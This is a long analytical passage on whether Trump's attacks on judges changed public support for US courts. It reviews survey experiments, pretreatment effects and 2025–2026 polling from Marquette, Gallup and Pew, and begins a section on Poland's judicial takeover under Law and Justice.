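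Kromphardt and Salamone had reason to expect this because authoritarians tend to defer to the executive and distrust courts that protect outsiders, and people who care little about democratic norms might respond in the same way. These attitudes may therefore help explain responses to the attacks, in addition to liking Trump and believing him. Two voters who admire him equally might disagree about an attack on a judge if only one thinks that judges should be able to stop a president. As with trust, though, researchers cannot assign democratic values at random.

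The hostile tweet was about James Robart, the district judge who had blocked the travel ban, but it did not name him, and the survey questions were about the Supreme Court. Kromphardt and Salamone thought most people would read the tweet as a general complaint about judges who interfere with law enforcement. They considered their test conservative because anyone who recognised the case would have had little reason to think worse of the Supreme Court. The change in specific support is therefore more impressive, but the lack of change in diffuse support is less informative, since an attack on the Supreme Court itself might have had a larger effect.

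This pattern fits Easton's distinction well, but legitimacy may still fall later. Davis and Hitt found a close link between the two kinds of support. If that link means that lower approval eventually reduces legitimacy, an experiment that measures both within minutes of a tweet would detect only the drop in approval.

### One of four tweets

In 2019 the political scientists Shaun Bowler, Miguel Carreras and Jennifer Merolla randomly assigned 1,000 US residents to read one of four Trump tweets. They published the results in *Political Research Quarterly* in 2022. *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress, and the courts often backfired* (Dolan 2022) gives the texts. In one tweet, Trump blamed "Judicial Activism and Interference by the 9th Circuit" for keeping border security staff from doing their job. In another he called the news media dangerous and sick, and in a third he said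 he would act on health care himself because Congress couldn't get its act together.

The control group also read a Trump tweet, one mocking Arnold Schwarzenegger's television ratings. Democrats in every group had therefore just been reminded of Trump and his manner, so any difference between the groups came from what he said about the institutions. But the comparison would miss any effect that all Trump tweets have.

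None of the three attacks changed how likely people were to agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. The attacks reduced support for strong leaders among Democrats but had no apparent effect among Republicans. After the tweet about the media, people were also less willing to let the president revoke the licence of a news organisation that publishes inaccurate information about the government. Democrats accounted for most of that change.

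Two results went the other way. Independents who read the attack on Congress became more supportive of a president disregarding Congress and the courts, and Republicans who read the attack on the media became more supportive of a president disregarding Congress. Democrats mostly moved in the opposite direction. Neither result involved the tweet about the Ninth Circuit, and either could be due to chance. With three attacks, three party groups and at least four outcomes, the experiment allowed at least 36 comparisons, and about two in 36 would be statistically significant by chance. It could also have missed real changes because its groups were small. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 250 people, probably including fewer than 100 Republicans.

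Carreras sees "significant pushback" in the Democrats' answers and suggests that polarisation may have an upside, because supporters of the party out of power rally to democratic norms. However, *It's Not Just Trump*, a study of every administration between 2006 and 2021, found that partisans of both parties supported such norms less when their own party held the presidency. Democrats who wanted a weaker president in 2019 might have objected less if a Democratic president had attacked the same court.

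### Pretreatment

Carreras cautioned that Trump's rhetoric had probably already weakened Republicans' democratic norms between 2016 and 2019, and that the effect was "priced in" by the time of the experiment. Researchers call this problem pretreatment, which occurs when people have already received a message similar to the experimental one before they take part.

Slothuus (2015) explains in *Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* that earlier exposure interferes in this way only if people noticed a similar message, it changed their opinion, and the change lasted until the experiment. The experiment then measures only the effect of one more message, as Nelson and Gibson's may have done in 2017. A control group doesn't correct for this, because its members have heard the earlier messages too.

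Testing the effect of one more message can reveal little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a president's supporters have read 200 of his attacks on judges, and researchers show half of the supporters another one. The table gives the effect on diffuse support, on the 0-to-1 scale, under three assumptions about how the attacks work.

| How the attacks work | Effect of the first 200 | Effect of the next one |
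|---|---|---|
| They have no effect | 0 | 0 |
| Each one does the same small amount of harm | −0.10 | −0.0005 |
| The early ones do most of the harm | −0.10 | almost 0 |

In the last row, each attack moves people 5 percent of the remaining way towards a level of support 0.10 below where they began:

total fall after *n* attacks = 0.10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The first attack lowers support by 0.005, the first 14 do about half of the total harm, and one more attack after 200 lowers support by less than a millionth. An ordinary experiment that tested the effect of one more attack could not tell whether the president had already made none, 14 or 200. With 250 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 0.25, a difference between groups has to reach about 0.04 to be statistically significant. Researchers would find no significant effect in any of the three cases, although in two of them the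 president's earlier attacks had already greatly reduced support for the courts.

Slothuus concludes from this kind of reasoning that researchers are most likely to find no effect when a party's influence outside the experiment is strongest. He tested the idea in two experiments on party cues (information about which party supports a policy). Earlier exposure to a party's position and knowledge of its general reputation both greatly changed the cues' effects, especially among people who follow politics closely.

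Reputation matters for attacks on judges as well. A Republican who had never seen the tweet about the Ninth Circuit could have guessed Trump's opinion of a court that kept ruling against him. Slothuus gives a similar example from another researcher's earlier experiment, in which Democrats answered much the same way whether or not the survey told them that their party supported a liberal policy. That researcher concluded that the party had little influence, but the Democrats may have already known their party's position and adopted it long before.

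However, pretreatment can explain the Republicans' unchanged answers only if the effects of earlier attacks lasted or Trump attacked often enough to keep renewing them. If those effects had worn off within a few weeks, a new attack should have moved Republicans again.

This explanation also doesn't easily account for the Democrats, who had been hearing about Trump's attacks for just as long but whose answers still changed. Perhaps they knew his views but seldom read his tweets. They may also have reacted with a brief irritation that fades each time and can therefore recur. In that case, the backlash in the experiment would be real but short-lived, while any earlier loss of support among Republicans might be lasting.

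### More messages and less familiar ones

One way to investigate pretreatment is to show people more tweets. *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality* (Dolan, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which 804 people each read 20 of Trump's tweets. His supporters became less supportive of political equality and of including everyone in politics, while people who disapproved of him may have become more supportive of the rule of law. The tweets affected supporters even though they had been listening to Trump for years, so earlier exposure had not used up all of his influence. But people's views on the power of courts may be harder or easier to change than their views on who should take part in politics.

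Researchers can also compare a familiar message with a less familiar one. *The Court of Public Opinion* (Markovits and O'Donohue 2025), published in *PNAS Nexus*, reports an experiment that allows this comparison, using videos of Trump and the special counsel Jack Smith. Each video lasted about a minute and concerned the charge that Trump had mishandled classified documents, which legal experts considered one of the strongest cases against him.

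PsyPost reports that Trump's video had no significant effect on the four main outcomes: support for him, support for the prosecution, hostility to the other party and willingness to retaliate, for example by prosecuting Democratic officials. It did make his supporters slightly more likely to believe the factual allegations. O'Donohue (2024), in *Trump's Classified Documents Case Moves Public Opinion*, suggests that this was because Trump argued that Biden and many other presidents would be guilty of the same thing, which implied that he had kept the documents.

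Smith's video made people who did not already support Trump less likely to say they would vote for him in the Republican primary and more likely to see the prosecution as politically neutral. Trump's supporters developed a much lower opinion of Smith after seeing it, which Markovits and O'Donohue call a "shoot the messenger" effect. Smith had been little known before, so many of them may have been forming an opinion of him for the first time.

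In *A Dilemma for Democracy*, an interview published by Harvard Griffin GSAS, O'Donohue says familiarity explains the difference, since most voters had heard Trump's account many times and fewer had heard the prosecutor's. That is plausible, but the two videos also differed in speaker, argument and tone. A cleaner test would have the same speaker make a familiar charge to some people and a new one to others.

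Polls taken during the prosecutions count somewhat against the idea that Trump's words had already done great damage. O'Donohue cites surveys by the Polarization Research Lab in which Trump's indictments did not cause a significant, lasting rise in support for violating democratic norms. The respondents heard his complaints as much as they normally would in daily life. The surveys cannot rule out harm from his earlier attacks on prosecutors and judges.

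Markovits and O'Donohue surveyed only Republicans and independents, so their experiment could not detect a backlash among Democrats or measure a net effect on the country. They also found that about three quarters of respondents agreed that leaders should obey court decisions they disagree with and that the losers of elections should hand over power peacefully. But according to O'Donohue, people were much more willing to break such rules when a question involved their own party's interests.

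### Accepting a ruling that your candidate loses

Bartels and Kramon (2025), in *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, put that conflict into the question. They ran four surveys between October and December 2020, each with about 1,000 new respondents from a random sample of American adults. They surveyed people as events unfolded rather than showing them an attack, which would have added one more message to hundreds.

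Respondents to the first three surveys said whether they agreed that a candidate should accept a Supreme Court ruling on the outcome of the election "even if he loses". The candidate was Donald Trump for a randomly chosen half of the respondents and Joe Biden for the rest.

This is a harder test than the usual statements about the Court. A person can oppose making the Court less independent without losing anything, but agreeing with this statement may mean accepting that her candidate should give up the presidency. Gibson's remark that legitimacy is for losers applies almost literally here. Choosing the candidate at random also helps reveal people who support the Court only when it suits them, since someone who respects its authority should give the same answer for both men. More than 90 percent of Democrats said that Trump should accept a ruling, and more than 90 percent of Republicans said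 the same of Biden, so a survey that asked only about the opposing candidate would have found almost universal respect for the Court.

The next table shows the percentage of people who said their own party's candidate should accept a ruling. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between that figure and the figure for the opposing candidate, adjusted for age, race, sex, income and education. A gap of zero would mean that the candidate's party made no difference to people's answers.

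| Survey | Democrats: Biden should accept | Gap | Republicans: Trump should accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9–19, after Trump nominated Amy Coney Barrett to the Court | 69% | 24 | 76% | 17 |
| October 27–November 2, after the Senate confirmed her | 62% | 30 | 86% | 8 |
| November 9–14, after news networks declared Biden the winner | 48% | 48 | slightly below 86% | about 8 |
| December 18–29, after the Court dismissed a challenge to the result | 73% | close to the Republicans' | 76% | 19 |

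In November, only 38 percent of strong Democrats said that Biden should accept a ruling against him. Bartels and Kramon conclude that a ruling for Trump at that point could have set off a legitimacy crisis.

They attribute part of the risk to Barrett's appointment and part to the way Trump talked about it. Republican senators had refused to consider Obama's nominee nine months before the 2016 election, yet they confirmed Barrett eight days before the 2020 one. Trump said beforehand that disputes over mail-in ballots would reach the Court and that "you're going to need nine justices up there". Unlike when he attacked judges, he was presenting the Court as an ally. This gave Democrats a reason to distrust it, whereas an insult from him might have made them defend it. A president may therefore be able to harm a court's standing among his opponents by suggesting that it is on his side.

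The surveys cannot show how much the appointment and the rhetoric each contributed, because there is no figure from before either one. Trump made those remarks on September 22 and nominated Barrett on September 26, and the first survey began on October 9. Between the first two surveys, while the Senate was confirming her, acceptance fell by seven points among Democrats, a change that could easily be due to chance (p=0.12), and rose by ten points among Republicans, which is harder to attribute to chance (p=0.01). The confirmation seems to have made Republicans more comfortable with a ruling from the Court, and there is weaker evidence that it made Democrats less comfortable with one.

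The largest fall among Democrats, from 62 to 48 percent, came after the election. Bartels and Kramon acknowledge an obvious alternative explanation, which is that Democrats believed Biden had won and did not want a court to take the victory away. They also point out that refusing to accept a ruling might be a defence of democracy if people feared that the Court would overturn a fair election without good grounds. A low figure in their surveys therefore means that the Court would have had trouble getting people to accept a decision, but not always that they had stopped respecting its authority.

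On December 11, the Court dismissed a lawsuit in which Texas tried to invalidate the electoral votes of four states that Trump had lost. Acceptance among Democrats then rose to 73 percent. Bartels and Kramon attribute the rise to the Court showing that it would not simply do what Trump wanted, but it had also become easier for Democrats to say yes. The question now asked whether a candidate should accept all the Court's decisions on the election, "even for cases he loses", and by then the Electoral College had voted and Biden was unlikely to lose in court.

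After the dismissal, Trump tweeted that the Court "really let us down" and had shown "No Wisdom, No Courage". In the survey that began a week later, the share of Republicans who said that Trump should accept the Court's decisions had fallen since November, back to 76 percent (p=0.02), and about 34 percent of strong Republicans said that he should not accept them. Losing the case may have been enough to cause that fall without the tweet. Even so, three quarters of Republicans said that Trump should accept the decisions while he was refusing to concede.

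The Court's broader standing seems to have recovered quickly, or never to have fallen. Bartels and Kramon cite Gibson's finding that its legitimacy did not decline between June and December 2020. In their own surveys after Biden's inauguration, support for the Court's power to decide election disputes was high in both parties, although the question no longer asked respondents to imagine their candidate losing. They also cite research that found the Court's legitimacy fell among Democrats after the fight over Barrett's seat. If Bartels and Kramon had surveyed people only before that fight and after the inauguration, they would have missed the weeks in November when most Democrats did not want Biden to accept a defeat in court.

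## Trump's attacks on judges in his second term

In December 2020, most Republicans said Trump should accept the Supreme Court's decisions on the election, even while he was attacking the Court. His second term, which began in January 2025, has been a much longer test of that attitude. In 2025 he attacked district judges who blocked his policies, and in 2026 he attacked the Supreme Court too. Pollsters surveyed the public every couple of months throughout. The attacks usually followed rulings that Trump's supporters had reason to dislike anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of an attack from that of the ruling.

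### The call to impeach Judge Boasberg

On March 15, 2025, James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, ordered the administration to stop deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798. Planes already on their way to El Salvador did not turn back. Three days later Trump called Boasberg a "Radical Left Lunatic" on social media and demanded his impeachment, as did some Republicans in Congress. Within hours Chief Justice John Roberts replied, without naming Trump, that impeachment "is not an appropriate response to disagreement concerning a judicial decision" and that the government could appeal.

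Removing a judge takes a majority in the House and two thirds of the Senate, so the demand had little chance of success. It could still change what people thought a president may do to a judge who rules against him. In May 2025, Marquette Law School (2025) asked 1,004 adults whether judges who had ruled against some of Trump's actions should be impeached. One version of the question mentioned calls from members of Congress for impeachment, and the other mentioned calls from Trump. Thirty percent favoured impeachment in both versions, but mentioning Trump instead of members of Congress shifted support among Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions.

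| Group | Favour impeachment, Congress named | Favour impeachment, Trump named | Shift in points | Estimated people per version | Margin of error of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44% | 54% | +10 | 220 | ±11 |
| Independents | 31% | 26% | −5 | 65 | ±18 |
| Democrats | 12% | 9% | −3 | 215 | ±7 |
| Everyone | 30% | 30% | 0 | 500 | ±7 |

The last two columns are estimates. Marquette's other results imply that about 44 percent of respondents were Republicans, 13 percent independents and 43 percent Democrats, and the estimates assume that half of each group read each version. For two versions with *n* people each, in which shares *p* and *q* favour impeachment, the margin is

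1.96 × 1.16 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]

The formula includes a factor of 1.16 because Marquette's stated margin of error for the whole survey, 3.6 points, is about 16% wider than that of a simple random sample of the same size. For Republicans, the formula gives 1.96 × 1.16 × √[(0.246 + 0.248) / 220], or about 11 points.

Each shift is within its margin of error, though the Republican shift comes close to exceeding it. The 13-point difference between the Republican and Democratic shifts is about as large as its own margin of error. The survey is therefore fair evidence that Trump's name pushed the parties apart, but only weak evidence of a backlash among either Democrats or independents alone.

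The cancellation is also less neat than the matching totals suggest. Multiplying each shift by the group's share of the public gives the net effect:

(0.44 × 10) − (0.13 × 5) − (0.43 × 3) ≈ +2.5 points

Based on these figures, naming Trump should have raised total support for impeachment from about 28.5 to 31 percent. Rounding and a slightly different mix of parties in the two halves of the sample could explain why Marquette got 30 percent both times. Because the total has a margin of error of seven points, naming Trump might have raised or lowered support nationwide by several points.

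Both groups of respondents read about a call for impeachment, so the comparison measures only the effect of naming Trump as its source, not the effect of the call itself. Trump had said what he wanted two months earlier, so many Republicans who read about members of Congress must also have known his position, and some of the 44 percent may already have been following him. The question also named Trump, as in Armaly's 2016 experiments, so some Republicans may only have been siding with him.

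### Support for ignoring rulings

The Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan support for ignoring out-party court decisions* (2025) tracks weekly whether people think elected officials from their own party "should sometimes consider ignoring court decisions" by judges appointed by presidents of the other party. Historically, about 15 percent or fewer of each party had agreed. At the start of 2025 the figure was 12 percent for both. By early April it had doubled to nearly 24 percent among Republicans and was 30 percent among those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, while it had slipped to 10 percent among Democrats. By mid-May the Republican figure had fallen to 18 percent.

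The lab suggests that court orders against Trump's policies caused some of the change. The gap between the parties grew sharply in February, when judges began to block his cuts to federal funding. Trump demanded Boasberg's impeachment on March 18, after the rise had started, but his demand may have added to it, since the peak came two or three weeks later. If about 400 Republicans answered each week, each weekly figure has a margin of error of about four points. The highest week in a series is also likely to be partly a fluke, but a doubling is far more than chance would produce. About six weeks after the peak, half of the increase had disappeared, although the administration was still fighting the courts.

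In Marquette's polling on a similar question, 79 percent of Republicans said in December 2024 that a president must obey Supreme Court rulings, and 78 percent said so in May 2025. The share of independents stayed at 78 percent. The share of Democrats rose from 79 to 93 percent, which accounts for all of the increase among adults overall, from 79 to 84 percent.

The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Marquette polled in late March and early May, so it missed the week of the lab's peak. The lab's question also encourages people to think about judges from the other side, while Marquette's is about the Supreme Court, where Republican appointees have a majority. When Marquette asked about "a federal court" instead, 28 percent of Republicans said the president could ignore the ruling, close to the lab's April figure.

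In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the Trump administration to facilitate the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had mistakenly deported to El Salvador. Marquette found that 59 percent of Republicans opposed that decision, but 75 percent of those opponents said presidents must obey the Court. Gibson considers this kind of acceptance by the losing side the real test of legitimacy.

However, Marquette asks respondents whether the president "has the power" to ignore a ruling or is "required" to follow it. A respondent can correctly answer that the law requires the president to obey and still not mind if he refuses. Republicans' answers changed on the lab's question, which is closer to measuring what people want officials to do.

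### The rulings of 2026

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that Trump had no authority to impose his global tariffs under an emergency-powers law. Stohr reports that Trump called Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, two of the three justices he had appointed, "an embarrassment to their families". In June the Court struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship and temporarily blocked him from removing Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve. In mid-September it rejected his attempt to rewrite the rules on mail-in voting. Lotz (2026) reports in *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less* that Trump responded with a long post about his defeats on tariffs, citizenship and voting, complaining that the justices "are not the people I interviewed" for the job.

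Trump also won often at the Court, which let him dismiss the heads of independent agencies, tighten asylum rules and go ahead with a White House ballroom. Republicans who disliked the Court's record that year had to weigh his defeats more heavily than these victories, and his posts gave them a reason to do so.

Throughout this period, Marquette asked about the Court's job performance, which is a measure of specific support. The next table combines figures from Marquette Law School (2026) and Conway (2026), *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*.

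| Survey | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27–February 6, 2025 | 84% | 46% | 19% | 51% |
| March 17–27 | 79% | 45% | 31% | 54% |
| May 5–15 | 78% | 43% | 31% | 53% |
| July 7–16 | 81% | 45% | 18% | 49% |
| September 15–24 | 81% | 43% | 19% | 50% |
| November 5–12 | 74% | 33% | 17% | 44% |
| January 21–28, 2026 | 78% | 26% | 17% | 44% |
| April 8–16 | 70% | 29% | 19% | 42% |
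| May 20–26 | 76% | 39% | 20% | 46% |
| July 22–29 | 74% | 35% | 22% | 47% |
| September 2–9 | 71% | 36% | 19% | 43% |

Most of the 13-point fall in Republican approval between the first row and the last reversed a rise that came as Trump returned to the White House. In December 2024, before he took office, 74 percent of Republicans approved of the Court. By February 2025, 84 percent did. Approval was back to 74 percent by July 2026, and the further drop to 71 percent in September was within the margin of error.

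Republican approval fell most steeply after the tariff ruling, from 78 percent in January 2026 to 70 percent in April. The margin of error for a change between two of these surveys is about six points among Republicans, so the drop was probably real. Six weeks later, approval was 76 percent. In July, after the June defeats and Trump's complaints about them, it was 74 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Marquette finished its September survey a few days before the ruling on mail-in voting, so neither that ruling nor Trump's post about it could have affected the 71 percent approval recorded then.

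Republican approval had also fallen by seven points between September and November 2025, before the Court had decided any of these cases. That fall was almost the same size as the drop in April. Approval among Republicans evidently moves by several points for reasons unrelated to a particular defeat for Trump, which is a reason not to make too much of the April drop.

Overall approval fell by ten points between March and November 2025, and Democrats account for most of the decline. When each group's change is weighted by its share of the sample, Democrats contributed about six of those points, Republicans about two and independents the rest.

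Democrats' approval of the Supreme Court rose from 19 percent in early February 2025 to 31 percent in the survey of March 17–27, which began the day before Trump demanded Judge Boasberg's impeachment and Chief Justice Roberts rebuked him. The timing is consistent with a backlash in the Court's favour, although the rise could have begun weeks earlier. The gain had disappeared by July, after the Court restricted the power of district judges to block a policy nationwide. In 2026 the Court issued a tariff ruling that 92 percent of Democrats favoured, and Trump insulted the justices who made it, but Democratic approval rose only from 17 percent in January to 19 percent in April.

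### Separating the attacks from the rulings

John Malcolm, a legal analyst at a conservative foundation, told Stohr he was not surprised to see Republicans turning against the Court, and said, "I attribute that to Donald Trump." Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) offers a different explanation, that Republicans were disappointed by the rulings themselves. The timing alone does not show which explanation is right.

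Rulings can reduce support for the Supreme Court this much without attacks from a president. In 2015, after the Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide and upheld the main funding provisions of Obama's health care law, Gallup found that only 18 percent of Republicans approved of its work. Obama, a Democrat, had welcomed both decisions.

Republicans also had their own opinions of the policies. In April 2026, Marquette Law School found that 79 percent of Republicans who approved of Trump's handling of tariffs opposed the tariff ruling, compared with 16 percent of those who disapproved. Some of those who approved must have done so because Trump liked the tariffs, but by then they did not need him to tell them that the ruling was bad. Republicans who had heard a lot about the decision were more likely to oppose it (70 percent) than those who had heard little or nothing (56 percent). The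 first group had presumably heard Trump's attacks too, but they also follow politics more closely, which would make them more partisan anyway.

Marquette asked about three other cases before and after the Court decided them. The table shows the share of Republicans who wanted the outcome Trump opposed, and the share who favoured the ruling after the Court reached that outcome.

| Case | Wanted this outcome, April 2026 | Favoured the ruling, July 2026 |
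|---|---|---|
| Striking down the order on birthright citizenship | 46% | 40% |
| Letting states count mail ballots that arrive late | 25% | 45% |
| Stopping Trump from removing a Federal Reserve governor | 37% | 51% |

Republican support rose sharply in two of the three cases, though it should have fallen in all three if Trump's displeasure decided what his party thought. Some Republicans may have accepted an outcome because the Court had endorsed it, as one would hope when a court has diffuse support. Support on the ballots question may also have risen because the July wording left out a possible conflict with federal law that the April wording had mentioned.

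The exception is the birthright ruling, the case people had heard most about. Forty percent of adults had heard a lot about it, compared with 21 percent for the ruling on late ballots. Marquette thinks attention to a decision tends to harden partisan views of it. A president can draw much of that attention, so his attacks may work partly by alerting his supporters to rulings they would otherwise have missed.

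Also in July, 82 percent of Republicans who approved of Trump's performance as president approved of the Court's, compared with 43 percent of Republicans who disapproved of his. This makes it less likely that his admirers were the ones turning against the Court, although they might have rated it higher still without the attacks, and very conservative Republicans may simply like both the president and a conservative Court. The gap suggests that Republican approval of the Court could also fall if some Republicans stopped approving of Trump. If a tenth of Republicans did so and came to rate the Court as his other Republican critics do, approval of the Court among Republicans would drop by 0.10 × (82 − 43), or about four points, even if his attacks had persuaded no one.

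Polls show signs of such general discontent. Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) put approval of Trump at 34 percent, the lowest of either of his terms, and approval of Congress at 13.5 percent, down from 23.2 percent a year earlier. Gallup found that same summer that confidence was at or near its lowest point for 12 of the 14 institutions it has followed since 1993, most of which Trump had not been attacking.

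Republicans who thought the Court sided against Trump did not judge it more harshly either. In July, 63 percent of Republicans believed the Court rarely or never ruled for his administration, a belief Stohr calls inaccurate. Trump's complaints may have encouraged it. Yet 74 percent of the Republicans who held this belief approved of the Court, the same share as among other Republicans.

Most adults supported the rulings that angered Trump. In Marquette's July survey, 66 percent favoured the decision on tariffs and 63 percent favoured the one on birthright citizenship. These episodes therefore differ from court-baiting, in which a leader blames judges for blocking something that most people want. Majorities favoured 11 of the 13 decisions that Marquette asked about, but only 47 percent of adults approved of the Court's work. Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, told Stohr that most people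 pay the Court little attention, which suggests that they do not base their ratings on a tally of its decisions. A president's description of the Court could therefore influence those ratings, but so could people's general mood.

### How far Republican approval fell

Pollsters disagree about how much Republicans' support for the Supreme Court declined in 2026. Gallup's figure is three times as large as Marquette's, while the Pew Research Center found almost no decline (Van Green, 2026, *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*).

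| Pollster | What Republicans said | Late summer 2025 | July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Approve of the Court's work | 79% | 58% | −21 |
| Marquette | Approve of the Court's work | 81% | 74% | −7 |
| Pew | Have a favourable opinion of the Court | 71% | 69% | −2 |

Sampling error explains part of the disagreement between the two polls. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July. If about 300 of them were Republicans, its 21-point change has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Marquette's change has a margin of about six. Both results would be compatible with a true fall of 11 or 12 points, which would still be a substantial loss in under a year.

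Pew's result probably differs from Gallup's because Pew asked a different question and counts independents who lean Republican as Republicans. Pew asked for people's opinion of the Court, which prompts them to think about the institution in general rather than what it has just done, as Gallup's question about its work does. In the same week, Republicans who were furious about tariffs could have told Gallup that the Court was doing a bad job and told Pew that they had a favourable view of it.

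Approval of the Supreme Court among the whole public also depends heavily on the pollster. Gallup reported 33 percent in July 2026, its lowest figure since it began asking in 2000, while Marquette reported 47 percent the same month. YouGov's *Only 31% of Americans approve of the Supreme Court* gives a lower figure than either. Comparing one pollster's figure from before an attack with another's from afterwards could therefore suggest a collapse or recovery that never happened.

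### *Dobbs* and the Democrats

In September 2026 Gallup also recorded its lowest ever trust in the federal judiciary. According to Lotz, 54 percent of Americans had little or no trust in it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Begins Term With Historically Low Ratings*, Jones (2026) reports that approval of the Supreme Court was 34 percent, one point above the record low set in July.

Democrats account for most of the long decline in trust in the judicial branch. In 2020, 58 percent of them had at least a fair amount of trust in it, and by September 2026 only 23 percent did. Trust among independents fell by some 20 points, to 42 percent. Most of the loss since September 2025, however, must have come from Republicans, 81 percent of whom trusted the judicial branch that year. Total trust fell from 49 percent that month, according to the Miami Herald, to no more than 46 percent a year later. Over the same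 period, trust among Democrats stayed at the 23 percent Gallup had reported in 2025, and trust among independents fell only two points, from 44 percent.

Democrats turned against the Court around the time of the *Dobbs* ruling on abortion in June 2022. In Marquette's surveys, overall approval of the Court was 54 percent in March 2022, 44 percent in mid-May and 38 percent in early July. The first ten-point drop came before the ruling because a draft of the decision leaked in early May.

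Gallup found that public approval of the Supreme Court rose only from 40 to 43 percent between September 2021 and the summer of 2022, but opinion shifted sharply within each party. Approval fell by 23 points among Democrats, to 13 percent, and rose by 29 points among Republicans, to 72 percent, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. The gap between the parties grew from 7 points to 59.

*Dobbs* was only one cause of the fall in Democrats' support for the Court. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with a favourable opinion of the Court fell from 65 percent in April 2021 to 46 percent in January 2022, before the draft leaked, and then to 28 percent in August 2022. This supports Davis and Hitt's view that *Dobbs* added to a decline already under way, though Pew measured favourable opinion rather than legitimacy, which Gibson measured.

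Democrats' opinion of the Court has not recovered since *Dobbs*. In July 2026, four years after that ruling, 25 percent viewed the Court favourably. Later rulings probably helped keep that figure low. Gallup found that trust among Democrats had recovered slightly by 2023, to 34 percent, but fell to 24 percent in 2024, after the Court granted presidents broad immunity from prosecution (Fortune, 2024). Among Republicans in Marquette's polling, the Court regained most of the support it had lost after the tariff ruling within weeks. Republicans had other reasons to like a Court with a conservative majority, whereas Democrats had few.

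### Views of the Court's power

Approval and favourable opinion are both closer to specific support than to diffuse support. Pew also asks whether the Supreme Court has too much power, too little or about the right amount. That question is closer to whether people would let a government curb the Court, and its results look quite different from those for approval and favourable opinion.

| Survey | Republicans: too much power | Democrats: too much power | Democrats: favourable opinion |
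|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 18% | 40% | 46% |
| August 2022 | 23% | 64% | 28% |
| July 2024 | 22% | 62% | 24% |
| August 2025 | 24% | 43% | 26% |
| July 2026 | 22% | 43% | 25% |

Republicans' views of the Court's power have barely changed since *Dobbs*. Pew conducted its latest survey from July 6 to 12, 2026, right after the birthright ruling and less than five months after Trump insulted the justices over tariffs. In that survey, 71 percent of Republicans thought the Court had the right amount of power, the same share as in 2024 and 2025. The attacks may have changed Republicans' approval of the Court's work, but they do not seem to have persuaded many more Republicans that it should have less power. This matches Kromphardt and Salamone's experiment, in which Trump's tweets changed only specific support.

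The share of Democrats who thought the Court had too much power fell by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, though their opinion of the Court hardly improved. Trump's return is the most likely reason. Democrats who detest the Court's rulings can still see the use of a powerful Court while he is president, which would also explain why so many more of them came to say that a president must obey the Court. This shift need not be a backlash against his attacks on judges, since Democrats could have reached the same view from his policies alone. If their support for the Court's authority depends on who is president, it may fall again under a Democrat, as *It's Not Just Trump* would predict.

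Pew's question covers only the Supreme Court, but Trump's main targets in 2025 were district judges, and Republicans were much less attached to them. In Marquette's May 2025 survey, 61 percent of Republicans said that the orders temporarily blocking Trump's policies were not a proper use of judicial authority. Boasberg had issued such orders. A president who wanted to defy a court would have more support from his party if he started with a district judge like Boasberg than if he started with the Supreme Court.

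Demands to change the Supreme Court itself come largely from Democrats. Conway reports that in September 2026, 79 percent of adults wanted to limit the justices' terms and 53 percent wanted to add justices. People can favour term limits without wishing the Court any harm. Stohr names Pete Buttigieg and Kamala Harris, both potential Democratic presidential candidates in 2028, among those pressing for more seats.

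## Poland's campaign against judges and its aftermath

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) attacked judges while it was taking over their courts, whereas Trump could insult judges but had no quick way to remove them. PiS won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015 and governed until December 2023. Its campaign against judges lasted for years and had state funding, unlike the attacks in the American experiments. But Poles heard the attacks and watched the takeover at the same time, so either could have caused a fall in trust.

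### The takeover, court by court

PiS lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary laws and appointments. It moved first on the Constitutional Tribunal, then on the National Council of the Judiciary, the Supreme Court and finally the ordinary courts (Bojarski 2021, *Civil Society Organizations for and with the Courts and Judges*). Researchers call this kind of takeover judicial capture.

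PiS targeted the Tribunal first because it can strike down laws that violate the constitution. Just before the 2015 election, the outgoing parliament chose five new Tribunal judges. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, refused to swear any of them in, and the new parliament chose five others. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five choices were valid and two were not, but Duda still did not swear in the three. The government also withheld some of the Tribunal's rulings from publication, and rulings have no legal effect until they are published. In December 2016 a PiS appointee, Julia Przyłębska, became the Tribunal's president. *In (Our) Courts We Trust!* (Kubińska and Luining, 2024) describes how the captured Tribunal then approved the appointment of its own new judges and the reorganisation of the National Council.

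The National Council nominates judges to every other court. Judges used to elect most of its members, but a law of December 2017 gave that power to parliament. Another law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them at once. PiS reversed that change after the European Union's top court intervened. The justice minister, who had also been chief prosecutor since 2016, replaced many presidents of the ordinary courts. The "muzzle law" of December 2019 made it easier to punish judges who questioned the new appointments.

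### The case for the reforms and the critics' answer

PiS's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, argued that the negotiated end of communism in 1989 had left the old elites, including judges, in place. In his view, these judges answered to nobody, and the Tribunal blocked policies that voters had chosen. "In a democracy, the sovereign is the people," he said, and no state authority, including the Tribunal, could disregard the laws their parliament passed. Lech Morawski, one of the judges whose appointment was in dispute, said the Tribunal had become too activist and parliament needed to recover its powers. PiS also promised faster courts.

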